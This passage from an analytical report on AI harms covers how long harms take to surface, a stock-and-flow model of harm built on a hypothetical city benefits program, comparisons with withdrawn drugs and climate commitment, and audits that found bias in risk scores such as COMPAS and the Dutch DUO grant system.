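| 2024 | 80 | 60 | too early to know |
| 2025 | 160 | too early to know | too early to know |

A simple count suggests that people find 70 per cent of harms in the year they begin (280 out of 400). That share is too high because only the harms from 2023 have had two years to surface. Of those 100 harms, 70 took a year or less and 30 took two years. Of the 210 harms from 2023 and 2024 that took a year or less, 120 (57 per cent) surfaced in the year they began. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.57 gives a corrected same-year share of 40 per cent. The corrected average lag is 0.9 years, compared with less than 0.4 in the simple count.

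This works only for lags of up to two years. The table would be the same if another 900 harms had begun in 2023 and nobody noticed them until 2030. Seaman and colleagues stress that no amount of such data can show what share of cases takes longer than the period of observation.

To go further, researchers must assume the shape of the whole distribution and extrapolate. In the first example, if they correctly assumed that the lags were exponential, they could work back from the observed average of 1.35 years to the true mean of 5. But an observed average of 1.40 years would imply a mean of 7.5, and 1.45 would imply 15, so a difference of about five weeks in the observed average triples the estimate. Even with 451 known cases, chance variation alone could put the estimate anywhere between roughly three and eleven years.

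The assumed shape of the curve can matter just as much. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted for self-driving cars has a mean of about 490 days, nearly three times the average in their data, because it allows for rare delays much longer than those they observed. Even when a curve fits well, researchers can check it only over the period they have observed. Seaman and colleagues warn that a separate group of cases, such as COVID-19 patients kept alive for a long time on ventilators, may have much longer delays that fall beyond that period. This seems a serious possibility for AI, because some failures happen in public while others are recorded in the files of an organisation that has no reason to look for them.

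None of these methods can measure harms that nobody ever finds. The exponential example assumes that every harm is eventually discovered, but an applicant whom a biased program rejected in 2020 may never learn why.

### What the databases leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases built from news stories leave out most gradual harm and overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. If slow and diffuse harms also take longest to discover, which seems likely, the databases underrepresent the cases with the longest lags.

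A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI systems do more harm per use, that more people use them, or that people report harm more often. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two cases for 2024. For 2025 they found twelve entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of these entries were about individual people and three were about safety tests, so nearly all of the total must come from the other three, which each described many cases. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single company disclosure can therefore make a harm look thousands of times more common than it did a year earlier.

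Company filings do not fill the gap, even under a lenient test. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as covered if a filing mentioned the type of risk behind it. They found that filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks on a system, but only 2 per cent of what they call social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A general warning from Microsoft that "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as a match. Even the 67 per cent therefore does not mean that companies had noticed those particular failures.

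The share of system failures that filings missed fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26. For social system harms, the share was 99 per cent before 2024 and has been 96 per cent since. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk when someone can make them pay for it, which is difficult if the harm falls on the public. Their data cannot rule out that such harms do cost companies money and still go undisclosed.

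Compulsory reporting would provide better dates, but few laws require it. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents, and the two American laws cover only a handful of leading developers. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm. These deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so they can shorten the time between discovery and the report but not the time before discovery. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect diffuse harms at all, in which case discovery depends on reports from the people affected.

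### The comparison with withdrawn drugs

Medicine has recorded this kind of delay for much longer. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied every drug they could find that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they looked up the dates of its launch, the first published report of the side effect and the first withdrawal in any country.

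| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The time from a drug's launch to the first report of harm roughly corresponds to an AI system's onset delay plus its detection lag. For drugs launched after 1960, it was at least five years in 31 per cent of cases, even though doctors had ways of reporting side effects and regulators had a duty to act on them. The time from the first report to withdrawal resembles the acknowledgement lag plus the time to stop the system. Faster reporting did not lead to faster withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier study of 95 drugs linked to deaths, found the longest delay for the sedative phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew in 1985, 56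 years after the first reported death.

These figures do not show that AI harms take equally long to find. The drug intervals start at launch, whereas the median of 117 days is counted from the start of the harm. Withdrawn drugs are also a small and unusual group, and many drug problems are found much sooner without leading to a withdrawal. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved by US regulators under a faster procedure. Of these, 36 later received a safety action, usually a new warning, and the median time to the first one was 2.2 years. Only two of the 52 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

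Truncation also affects the drug figures. Onakpoya and colleagues found that side effects of newer drugs were discovered sooner, and they attributed this largely to better monitoring. But their search ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2004 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about ten years. This cutoff must account for some of the apparent improvement.

Drug researchers can get around the problem because they know which drugs went on sale, including those that never caused trouble. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 (4.2 per cent) of the 528 new active substances Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 had been withdrawn. With a complete list, researchers can follow each drug from its launch and allow for the fact that those still on sale could yet be withdrawn. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an American study that put a new drug's chance of being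 withdrawn or given a new warning of the most serious kind at 20 per cent over 25 years. Half of those new warnings came within seven years of launch. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for AI because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, for most kinds of harm there are no public data on which systems are in use or how many people they affect.

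## The stock and flow of harm

When an AI harm goes undetected for years, the number of people it affects usually keeps growing. The flow of harm is the new harm a system causes per unit of time. The stock of harm is the system's past harm that nobody has repaired. Switching the system off ends the flow but leaves the stock, so how much this helps depends on how large the stock has become and what happens to it afterwards.

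Economists worked out the mathematics of this around 1970 for pollutants such as the insecticide DDT, which stay in the environment after people stop using them. Most of the mathematics also applies to AI, although the comparison is limited because wronged people differ from a chemical.

### The basic equation

Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, modelled an economy in which production adds to a stock of pollution while clean-up and natural decay reduce it. For an AI harm, let S be the stock, f the flow and r the remedy rate, which is the share of the stock that someone repairs each month. The stock then changes at the rate

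dS/dt = f − rS.

Suppose a system wrongs 20 people a month and its operator compensates 2 per cent of the outstanding victims each month. With 500 victims outstanding, the operator compensates 10 a month, so the stock grows by 10 a month. At 1,000 victims, the operator compensates 20 a month and the stock stops growing. In general, the stock levels off at f/r, where f is the number of people wronged each month and r is the fraction of outstanding victims compensated each month.

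A numerical example by Keeler and colleagues shows how much clean-up can change that level. Each period, their imaginary economy produces about 456 units of pollution and a tenth of the stock decays naturally. The stock levels off at about 4,560 units without clean-up, and at about 1,230 if the economy spends 7 per cent of its output on clean-up. People consume less in the cleaner economy but are slightly better off overall.

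A late-surfacing harm has no such ceiling at first. Until someone traces the harm to the system, nobody is looking for its victims, and r is close to zero. With a constant flow, the stock after t months is simply f × t. Once the operator stops the system at month T and starts repairing the harm, the stock shrinks according to

S(t) = S(T) × e^(−r(t−T)).

### How much a stop prevents

Imagine a city that pays some of its residents a housing allowance of €100 a month. A program reviews who is entitled to it and wrongly removes 20 people a month. The city discovers the error and stops the program after 60 months. Otherwise, it would have used the program until its planned replacement in month 96.

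By month 60 the program has wronged 1,200 people. Stopping the program then spares the 720 people it would have wronged in the remaining 36 months, or 37.5 per cent of the total of 1,920. If the city had discovered the fault and stopped the program after a year, it would have spared 87.5 per cent of them.

The percentage of harm prevented depends on a guess about how long the program would otherwise have run, but the stock is 1,200 in every case. If the city had planned to keep the program for ten years, the same stop would have prevented half of the total harm. If the city had planned to replace it in month 66, the stop would have prevented about 9 per cent.

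It also matters whether the flow is rising or falling. If the flow starts at f₀ and grows continuously at a rate g, the stock at month T is

S(T) = f₀ (e^(gT) − 1) / g,

and a stop at month T prevents the following share of the harm that the system would have caused by month H:

(e^(gH) − e^(gT)) / (e^(gH) − 1).

The flow might grow because other cities adopt the program, or shrink because staff learn to overrule its mistakes. The table compares the constant flow with flows that grow or shrink by 5 per cent a month, all starting at 20 people a month.

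| Flow | Wronged by month 60 | Spared by the stop | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,200 | 720 | 37.5% |
| Growing | 7,634 | 40,570 | 84% |
| Shrinking | 380 | 17 | 4% |

A late stop looks most successful when the flow is growing, which is also when it leaves the most victims. The 84 per cent figure is probably too high, because growth of 5 per cent a month would multiply the flow by more than 120 in eight years. Most flows could not grow nearly that much before the program ran out of cities to adopt it or residents to strike off.

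*The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that 972 of them, about 80 per cent, involved no stop of any kind. The count includes harms that ended on their own and single events, such as a crash, that left no flow of harm to stop, so it doesn't show how many harmful systems are still adding victims.

### Harm that appears after the stop

So far, each victim has lost money as soon as the program made its mistake. Suppose instead that the city grants the allowance for two years at a time. The program wrongly marks 20 people a month as ineligible for renewal, and their payments end 24 months later.

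When the city stops the program at month 60, it has wrongly marked 1,200 people, but only the 720 it marked before month 36 have lost money. The other 480 are still receiving the allowance. Their future losses are committed harm, meaning harm that will still appear after a stop because its cause has already acted. With a constant flow f and a delay of d months, committed harm is f × d, here 20 × 24 = 480. For two years after the stop, 20 people a month continue to lose their payments, as before, so anyone who judged the stop by the number of new complaints would conclude that it had failed.

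The delay hides a larger share of the harm when the flow is growing. At 5 per cent monthly growth, about 5,600 of the 7,634 wrongly marked people would not yet have lost their payments when the program stopped. An investigator who counted only visible losses would find about a quarter of the victims. If the flow were shrinking by 5 per cent a month, only about 46 of the 380 cases would still be hidden when the program stopped.

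The idea of committed harm comes from climate science. The oceans warm slowly, so temperatures lag behind greenhouse gas levels. *The Climate Change Commitment* (Wigley, 2005) estimated the committed warming under two assumptions. If atmospheric composition stayed as it was in 2000, the world would eventually warm by a further 0.2°C to more than 1°C. If emissions stayed constant instead, carbon dioxide would keep accumulating, and the warming would reach between 2°C and almost 6°C by 2400.

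The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, used both definitions and added the "zero emission commitment", the change still to come if emissions stop. This commitment is the closest parallel to shutting down an AI system.

Many people confused these definitions. *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?* (Matthews, 2023) recounts that the IPCC's models showed about 0.5°C of further warming over a century at constant concentrations, and that scientists and journalists widely took this as unavoidable however fast the world cut emissions. But if emissions stopped, oceans and plants would keep absorbing carbon dioxide and its concentration would fall, which would roughly cancel the delayed warming. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner, Siegert et al., 2023) reviews the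 evidence and concludes that the remaining warming is probably close to zero, though it could be well above or below that.

The city's 480 cases can be misread in the same way. That is how many will occur if the city stops the program and does nothing else. If it also corrects a random 10 per cent of the remaining false marks each month, it will reach about 298 of the 480 people before their payments end. At 2 per cent a month, it will reach about 99. It could do better by starting with the awards that are about to expire. Committed harm is therefore often the easiest part of the stock to deal with, provided the city can identify the people affected.

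Climate scientists also use the term "committed emissions" for what existing power stations and other equipment can be expected to emit unless their owners retire them early. Matthews considers these a more important source of unavoidable warming than the delays in the climate itself. AI systems can be similarly hard to retire. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may have the authority and the technical means to switch a system off but no workable way of doing without it. If the city needed a year to train staff to take over the reviews, and the flow fell evenly to zero during that year, the program would wrong another 120 people. The stop would then spare 600 people instead of 720.

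### Damage that continues every month

Counting victims is enough when each suffers a single loss, but it is misleading when the loss continues, as it does for people who have no allowance to live on. *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant* (Hoel and Karp, 2001) compares pollution taxes with quotas for problems in which the damage in each period depends on the accumulated stock, such as ozone depletion or heavy metals in rivers. Earlier comparisons assumed that the damage came from the flow of emissions.

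In the original version of the example, payments end at once. The 1,200 people the program has struck off by month 60 are together losing €120,000 a month, and they go on losing it after the city switches the program off. If each victim loses m euros a month and the city repairs the stock at rate r, the further loss is

m × S / r.

At a remedy rate of 2 per cent a month, the loss after the stop comes to 100 × 1,200 / 0.02, or €6 million. At 10 per cent it is €1.2 million. The victims had lost €3.6 million before the stop, so at the slower rate most of the loss occurs after the program stops. Restoring the allowance to half of them takes almost three years at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. Each month before repair begins adds €120,000.

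The same calculation gives the cost of one more mistake. According to *The economics of controlling stock pollutants*, a polluter should keep cutting emissions until preventing one more unit costs as much as all the future damage that unit would do. A count of the program's output might record a wrongful removal as a €100 loss, the amount the person loses in the first month. But if 2 per cent of outstanding mistakes are repaired each month, the expected total loss is €5,000, ignoring interest. At 10 per cent, it is €1,000.

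A constant remedy rate isn't always realistic, because a repair office with a fixed staff handles a fixed number of cases. If the city restored 24 allowances a month, which is 2 per cent of the original 1,200, it would finish in 50 months and the victims would lose a further €3 million. That is half as much as under the percentage rule, although repair starts at the same speed. The Dutch redress scheme, in which one foundation was completing about 300 claims a month, is closer to this fixed monthly number. The percentage rule suits cases in which the victims who are easiest to find are helped first and each remaining one takes longer.

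Newer pollution models separate natural decay from active clean-up. In *Network-Based Optimal Control of Pollution Growth* (2024), decay removes a share of the stock, while the amount removed by clean-up depends on how much society spends, and doubling the spending less than doubles that amount. Extra spending in the city could easily have diminishing returns too, if the new caseworkers need training or the last few hundred people have moved away.

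Repair can also have large fixed costs. Searching the city's files for everyone the program struck off costs about the same whether there are 200 such people or 1,200. Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls*, studied this situation for resources such as bridges and landfill sites, where a manager can either slow the deterioration or restore the resource at once. If restoration costs about the same however bad the condition is, the best policy is to let the quality fall to a certain level and then restore it. Maintenance should decline as restoration approaches, because filling cracks in a bridge is unnecessary if the bridge is about to be replaced.

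That is a good reason to search all the files in one campaign instead of waiting for complaints, but a poor reason to postpone the campaign until more victims have accumulated. Keohane and colleagues assume that restoration brings the resource back to a high standard from any starting point. That assumption can hold for a road surface, but it doesn't hold for a family that lost its home while waiting.

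Damage may also grow faster than the stock. Hoel and Karp assume that the damage in each period is cS + gS²/2, with constants c and g, so doubling the stock more than doubles the damage. This would fit the city if the people who lost their allowance were all competing for the same few cheap flats, because each further removal would make the search harder for those already looking. If their losses are independent, g is zero and the simpler calculation holds.

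### Harm that copies itself

Some harmful outputs multiply after a system has produced them. Suppose that each time the program strikes someone off, it leaves a false record marking that person as ineligible, and that other public bodies copy such records into their own files. Each existing record produces new copies at a rate of c per month, and officials delete records at a rate of r. After the program stops, the number of false records changes at the rate

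dS/dt = (c − r)S.

This is still the equation Keeler and colleagues used. They note that the natural decay rate can be negative, as with bacterial contamination, which grows by itself.

If there are 1,200 false records when the program is switched off, and each month 5 per cent are copied and 2 per cent are deleted, there will be about 3,530 three years later. If officials delete 10 per cent a month instead, there will be about 200. The stock shrinks only if deletion outpaces copying, and switching the program off changes neither rate.

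Harm that copies itself can look exactly like a growing flow. Suppose a program adds a steady 20 false records a month, the records copy themselves at 5 per cent a month from the first day, and nobody deletes any. By month 60 there are 7,634 false records, and about 402 new ones appear each month. A program whose own output started at 20 records a month and grew at 5 per cent a month would produce the same figures throughout. Stopping that second program at month 60 would cut the number of new records to none and prevent 84 per cent of the total expected by month 96. Stopping the first would cut new records only to 382 a month, and by month 96 there would be about 46,200 records instead of 48,200, a reduction of 4 per cent. Someone would have to find out where the new records come from to tell the two cases apart, because even a more careful count would be the same for both.

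Deletion also has to work everywhere. Perrings (2001), in *The economics of biological invasions*, explains that efforts to control invasive species or infectious diseases are only as effective as the weakest participant's, because the survivors in one place can spread again to the others. The false records behave in much the same way. Suppose that two agencies each hold 600 of them, that copying within each agency runs at 5 per cent a month, and that the first agency deletes 10 per cent a month and the second 2 per cent. The average deletion rate of 6 per cent exceeds the copying rate, but the total falls for only about six months before it starts to rise. After three years the first agency has about 100 false records and the second almost 1,770. If the second agency also sent copies to the first, the total would be higher still.

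### Four types of stock

These variations suggest sorting harms by what happens to the stock after a stop. It can fade, stay the same, keep hurting people or spread. The table shows what would happen to the city's 1,200 cases in the three years after the stop if nobody tried to repair them.

| Type | Version of the example | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fades | Routine reassessments restore 10% of the lost allowances each month | 33 people still without it |
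| Stays | Each person lost a single payment of €100 | 1,200 people, no further loss |
| Keeps hurting | Each person goes on losing €100 a month | 1,200 people, a further €4.32 million lost |
| Spreads | Other bodies copy the false records at 5% a month | About 7,260 false records |

The distinction between harm that ends with use and harm that outlasts it is at least as old as the equation. Keeler and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Edel, who distinguished contamination, where new damage depends on continued use, from "overdurability", where something keeps causing damage after its owners stop using it and is costly to remove.

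When a harm fades quickly, stopping its source is nearly all the remedy needed. Keeler and colleagues give noise as the extreme case. The stock of noise is no larger than the present flow, so controlling the flow also controls the stock. Their model also implies that when the stock of a useful pollutant is above a critical level, society should stop producing it until natural decay has brought the stock down, and then allow limited use again. For DDT, which decays very slowly, they conclude that a complete ban might be close to the best policy. An operator could similarly pause a useful AI system with a small, known fault and later allow limited use, although it would usually make more sense to correct the fault during the pause.

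Some harms remain after an AI system is stopped and need repair, but delaying the repair doesn't make them worse. If a harm keeps hurting people, how quickly it is repaired can matter more than when the system was stopped. If a harm spreads, officials may have to find and remove copies that the operator has never seen, such as flawed code that other programmers have reused.

A single mistake can belong to more than one type. A false record may cost someone €100 a month and also spread to other files. The type can also change over time, as when one missed payment leads to rent arrears and then eviction. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) uses the term "meta-harms" for features like these, which describe how a harm develops rather than what it damages. Its list includes long delays before a harm appears and feedback that makes harms reinforce one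 another. Separating how a harm develops from what it damages seems right, because the same injury, such as a lost allowance, can appear in every row of the table.

### Where the model breaks down

Adding harms together requires a common unit, and often there isn't one. If 1,190 people lose €100 each and ten lose their homes, a count of victims treats them all alike, while a sum in euros depends on how the homes are valued. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures harm along several axes instead of using a single total. In this example, that would mean separate stocks for lost income and lost homes, each with its own remedy rate. This is sensible, but the organisation that deploys the system chooses the axes and might leave out a harm it would prefer not to measure.

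Other harms have no individual victims to count. The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used to label incidents has a category for harm that arises in the wider systems around an AI, such as labour markets or public information, and it includes harm that exists only in aggregate. A thousand slightly misleading articles might make a town's residents less well informed without measurably harming any one of them. The equation could still describe this if researchers could measure how well informed people are, but the remedy rate could not mean the share of victims repaid, because there would be no list of people to compensate.

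The equation also treats the whole stock as repairable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the release of private information as "in some sense" irreversible, since nobody can make other people forget what they have read. Suppose that 300 of the city's 1,200 victims have suffered harm that no payment or correction can undo. The stock then shrinks towards 300 however fast the city works. The equation should therefore count those 300 cases separately and apply the remedy rate only to the other 900.

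*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* makes this split and uses it to derive formally that neither reviewing a system's actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. In its model, prevention means removing the system's ability to do the harm at all. The claim about undoing is true almost by definition, but the claim about review is more debatable, because a reviewer who catches a harmful action before it takes effect has prevented it. The result is more convincing for reviews that happen after the action takes effect, which includes any review of a harm that surfaces late.

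Finally, the model assumes that stopping the system ends the flow of harm, but the work that the system did usually continues. If the city goes back to human reviewers who wrongly strike off 15 people a month, the stop spares only five people a month, or 180 over 36 months. That is about 9 per cent of the original total, instead of 37.5 per cent. If the reviewers make 25 mistakes a month, stopping the system harms 180 more people over the same period than leaving it running. The Dutch tax authority's model raised the same problem, since reviewers without it would have applied the same harsh rules to other families. An estimate of what a stop prevents should therefore use the difference between the system's flow and its replacement's as the flow in the equation.

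The replacement may contain the same fault. Many organisations assemble their AI systems from models, data and tools that other companies supply. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argues that the parts of these supply chains are not separate enough to make a failure easy to isolate and correct. If the city's program depended on a faulty model from an outside company, a second program built on that model could keep striking off the same kinds of people. Stopping the city's program would also not affect other cities that use the model. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, and f falls to zero only when the whole process stops.

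## Bias in risk scores found by outside audits

A biased risk score can treat people unfairly from its first day in use without any single decision looking wrong. In five well-documented cases from the United States and the Netherlands, outsiders took four to eleven years to find the bias. Most of them had to compare thousands of people, using data that the operator had kept private or never collected.

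### Why no single decision reveals bias

Suppose a benefits office uses a score to decide whom to investigate. The score flags 5 per cent of native-born claimants and 6 per cent of immigrants, though the two groups are equally honest. At the lower rate, one in six of the flagged immigrants would not have been flagged, but the files don't show which ones. Every flagged immigrant may have a plausible reason for the flag, such as a recent change of address, so an auditor can see the bias only by comparing the two groups' rates.

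Rates also vary by chance, so an auditor needs many people to tell a real difference from an accidental one. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent if the groups do not really differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d. In the example, n is 16 × 0.055 × 0.945 / 0.01², or about 8,300 people in each group.

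An office that scores 1,000 immigrants a year would need more than eight years to reach that number. Adding more native-born claimants to the comparison can at most halve the number of immigrants required, so an auditor who started on the first day would still need over four years.

Larger differences are far easier to detect. About 440 people in each group are enough to distinguish a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Auditors have found several biases at least that large, so a shortage of cases cannot explain why those took so long to find.

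### The steps of an audit

Auditors need access to the scores, the information used to produce them and some record of which group each person belongs to. Researchers without access can send an organisation matched fictitious applications. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers can document disparities this way but have difficulty explaining them. Even a willing operator may lack the necessary data. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary for detecting bias, but lawyers still disagree about how this exception fits with the privacy rules.

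The auditors then choose what to measure. They can immediately check whom the system flagged, but checking whether the flags were right may mean waiting years for the outcomes. In fraud control, whether someone committed fraud is known only for people who were investigated, and they are not a random sample.

An auditor who tests twenty characteristics at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm even from a fair system. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests, this means the benefits office would need about 15,500 people in each group instead of 8,300.

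Finally, the auditors look for the variable responsible. Other characteristics can act as proxies for ethnicity, so deleting it from the inputs is not enough. Holstege and colleagues cite a European court ruling on pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. The rules did not mention sex, but more than 80 per cent of Spain's part-time workers were women, and the court found indirect discrimination. Auditors who have the model can change one input at a time and recalculate the score, while those who don't have to infer how it works from past decisions.

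### A health score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial risk scores to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one of these products. They had its scores, the components of its formula and the patients' later health records. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

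Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill patients with similar scores were. Among those the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify for the same help. They made up 17.7 per cent of the patients selected for it, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5 per cent.

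The bias arose because the developers had the algorithm predict how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they would be. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The score predicted costs accurately for both groups, so an auditor who used the developers' own measure of success would have found little wrong with it.

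The scores dated from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the algorithm had been in use for nearly six years or longer. The maker repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The maker's analysis largely answers that concern for this product, but not for competing products.

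### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

The operator or developer of a score can also accept an audit's numbers but dispute what they mean. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The data came from Broward County, Florida, where officials had used the score for about eight years. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

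The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk, a similar share of each group was arrested again, and both sides had calculated their figures correctly.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

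| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. In general, if a share b of a group reoffends, a share v of those flagged reoffend, and the score catches a share c of all reoffenders, the share of harmless people it flags is

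c × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v.

Suppose that, in each of two groups, a risk score flags the same share of the people who are later rearrested, and the same share of flagged people are rearrested. If the groups' overall rearrest rates differ, the score must wrongly flag different shares of the people who are not rearrested, unless it never wrongly flags anyone. Chouldechova published this result, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar one. No redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe while the two groups had different rearrest rates. Courts continued to use COMPAS after these results were published.

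The proof lets an operator answer almost any audit with a different measure, which can prolong the acknowledgement lag. But the measures are not all equally good. A defendant facing jail has reason to care most about false alarms, and rearrest rates partly reflect where the police patrol. The measures also do not settle the legal question. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts concluded that they cannot by themselves demonstrate or prevent discrimination, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*.

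### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used to pay a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students gave a false address, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a score to help decide whom to investigate. The rule was simple enough to work out by hand:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment).

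DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high-risk. It multiplied a student's points for age and distance from home by an education factor, which ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lowest levels of vocational training. The score could also be adjusted, mainly for how long the student had been living away from home. An 18-year-old who lived 15 kilometres from home got 50 points for age and distance. With no adjustment, a student in the lowest levels of vocational training would score 60 and a university student 40, so only the vocational student counted as high-risk.

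The rule contained nothing about ethnicity, and DUO did not record its students' migration background. Suspicion first arose from the complaints. Algorithm Audit, which later examined the system, dates the first news report to 21 June 2023 in *DUO CUB*, its page of data and documents. Journalists had found that more than 95 per cent of students who appealed against a DUO decision had a migration background. This strongly suggested bias but did not prove it, since students who appeal may differ from those who don't.

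About two weeks later, the education minister announced two outside investigations, by the accountancy firm PwC and by Algorithm Audit. Their reports reached parliament on 1 March 2024. DUO also asked Statistics Netherlands to match its records to data on where students and their parents were born. Statistics Netherlands returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so that nobody could identify a student. The resulting study, published in May 2024, found that students with a non-European background had been twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be marked high-risk by the score, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

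A difference that large can be detected in a small sample. If the true rates had been 15 and 30 per cent, about 125 students from each group would have been enough, and DUO scored more than 200,000 students in 2014 alone. Statistics Netherlands could presumably have produced the same totals years earlier if anyone had asked. The bias went undetected for about eleven years. After the journalists published, the official investigations took less than a year.

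Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on ethnicity. Their program repeatedly splits the students into clusters to find groups that the score treats very differently. It set aside a fifth of the data to check the result, because a program that searches for differences will tend to find some by chance. For 2014 it produced three clusters.

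| Typical students | Number | Marked high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, living near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University, living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

This result is less impressive than it looks because the program formed the clusters from the same three characteristics that determined the score, so it more or less rediscovered DUO's rule. The last column, which shows the possible discrimination, came from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool can only be a starting point for human judgement. It could still be useful when an auditor has no access to the rule, or when a model has hundreds of inputs and nobody knows which groups to compare.

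The audit also measured only whom DUO marked as high-risk, not who had cheated. DUO had manually reviewed 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the data for 2014 and 2019. European law allows indirect discrimination if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but DUO had to show that its criteria met this test. Students who live near their parents might well misreport their address more often, but Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling also discriminated by social class.

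The score covered more than 350,000 students, but far fewer suffered a direct loss. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance. The government apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan. That November it said it would refund more than 10,000 students, according to a headline on NL Times' *benefits scandal* page. The average is no more than about €6,000 per student.

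### Auditing the model itself

Auditors can work faster and learn more if they obtain the model. From 2017, Rotterdam used an algorithm with 315 inputs to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city's court of audit warned in 2021 that the algorithm could produce biased results, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year. The city later disclosed more than most operators have, giving the model and its code to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its analysis with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. By changing one characteristic at a time, the journalists showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score.

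Some faults are easier to find in the code than in the results. Since 2018 the Dutch probation services have used OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates the chance of reoffending from thirteen characteristics. Staff used it about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) reports the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's comparison of the services' software with the published formula.

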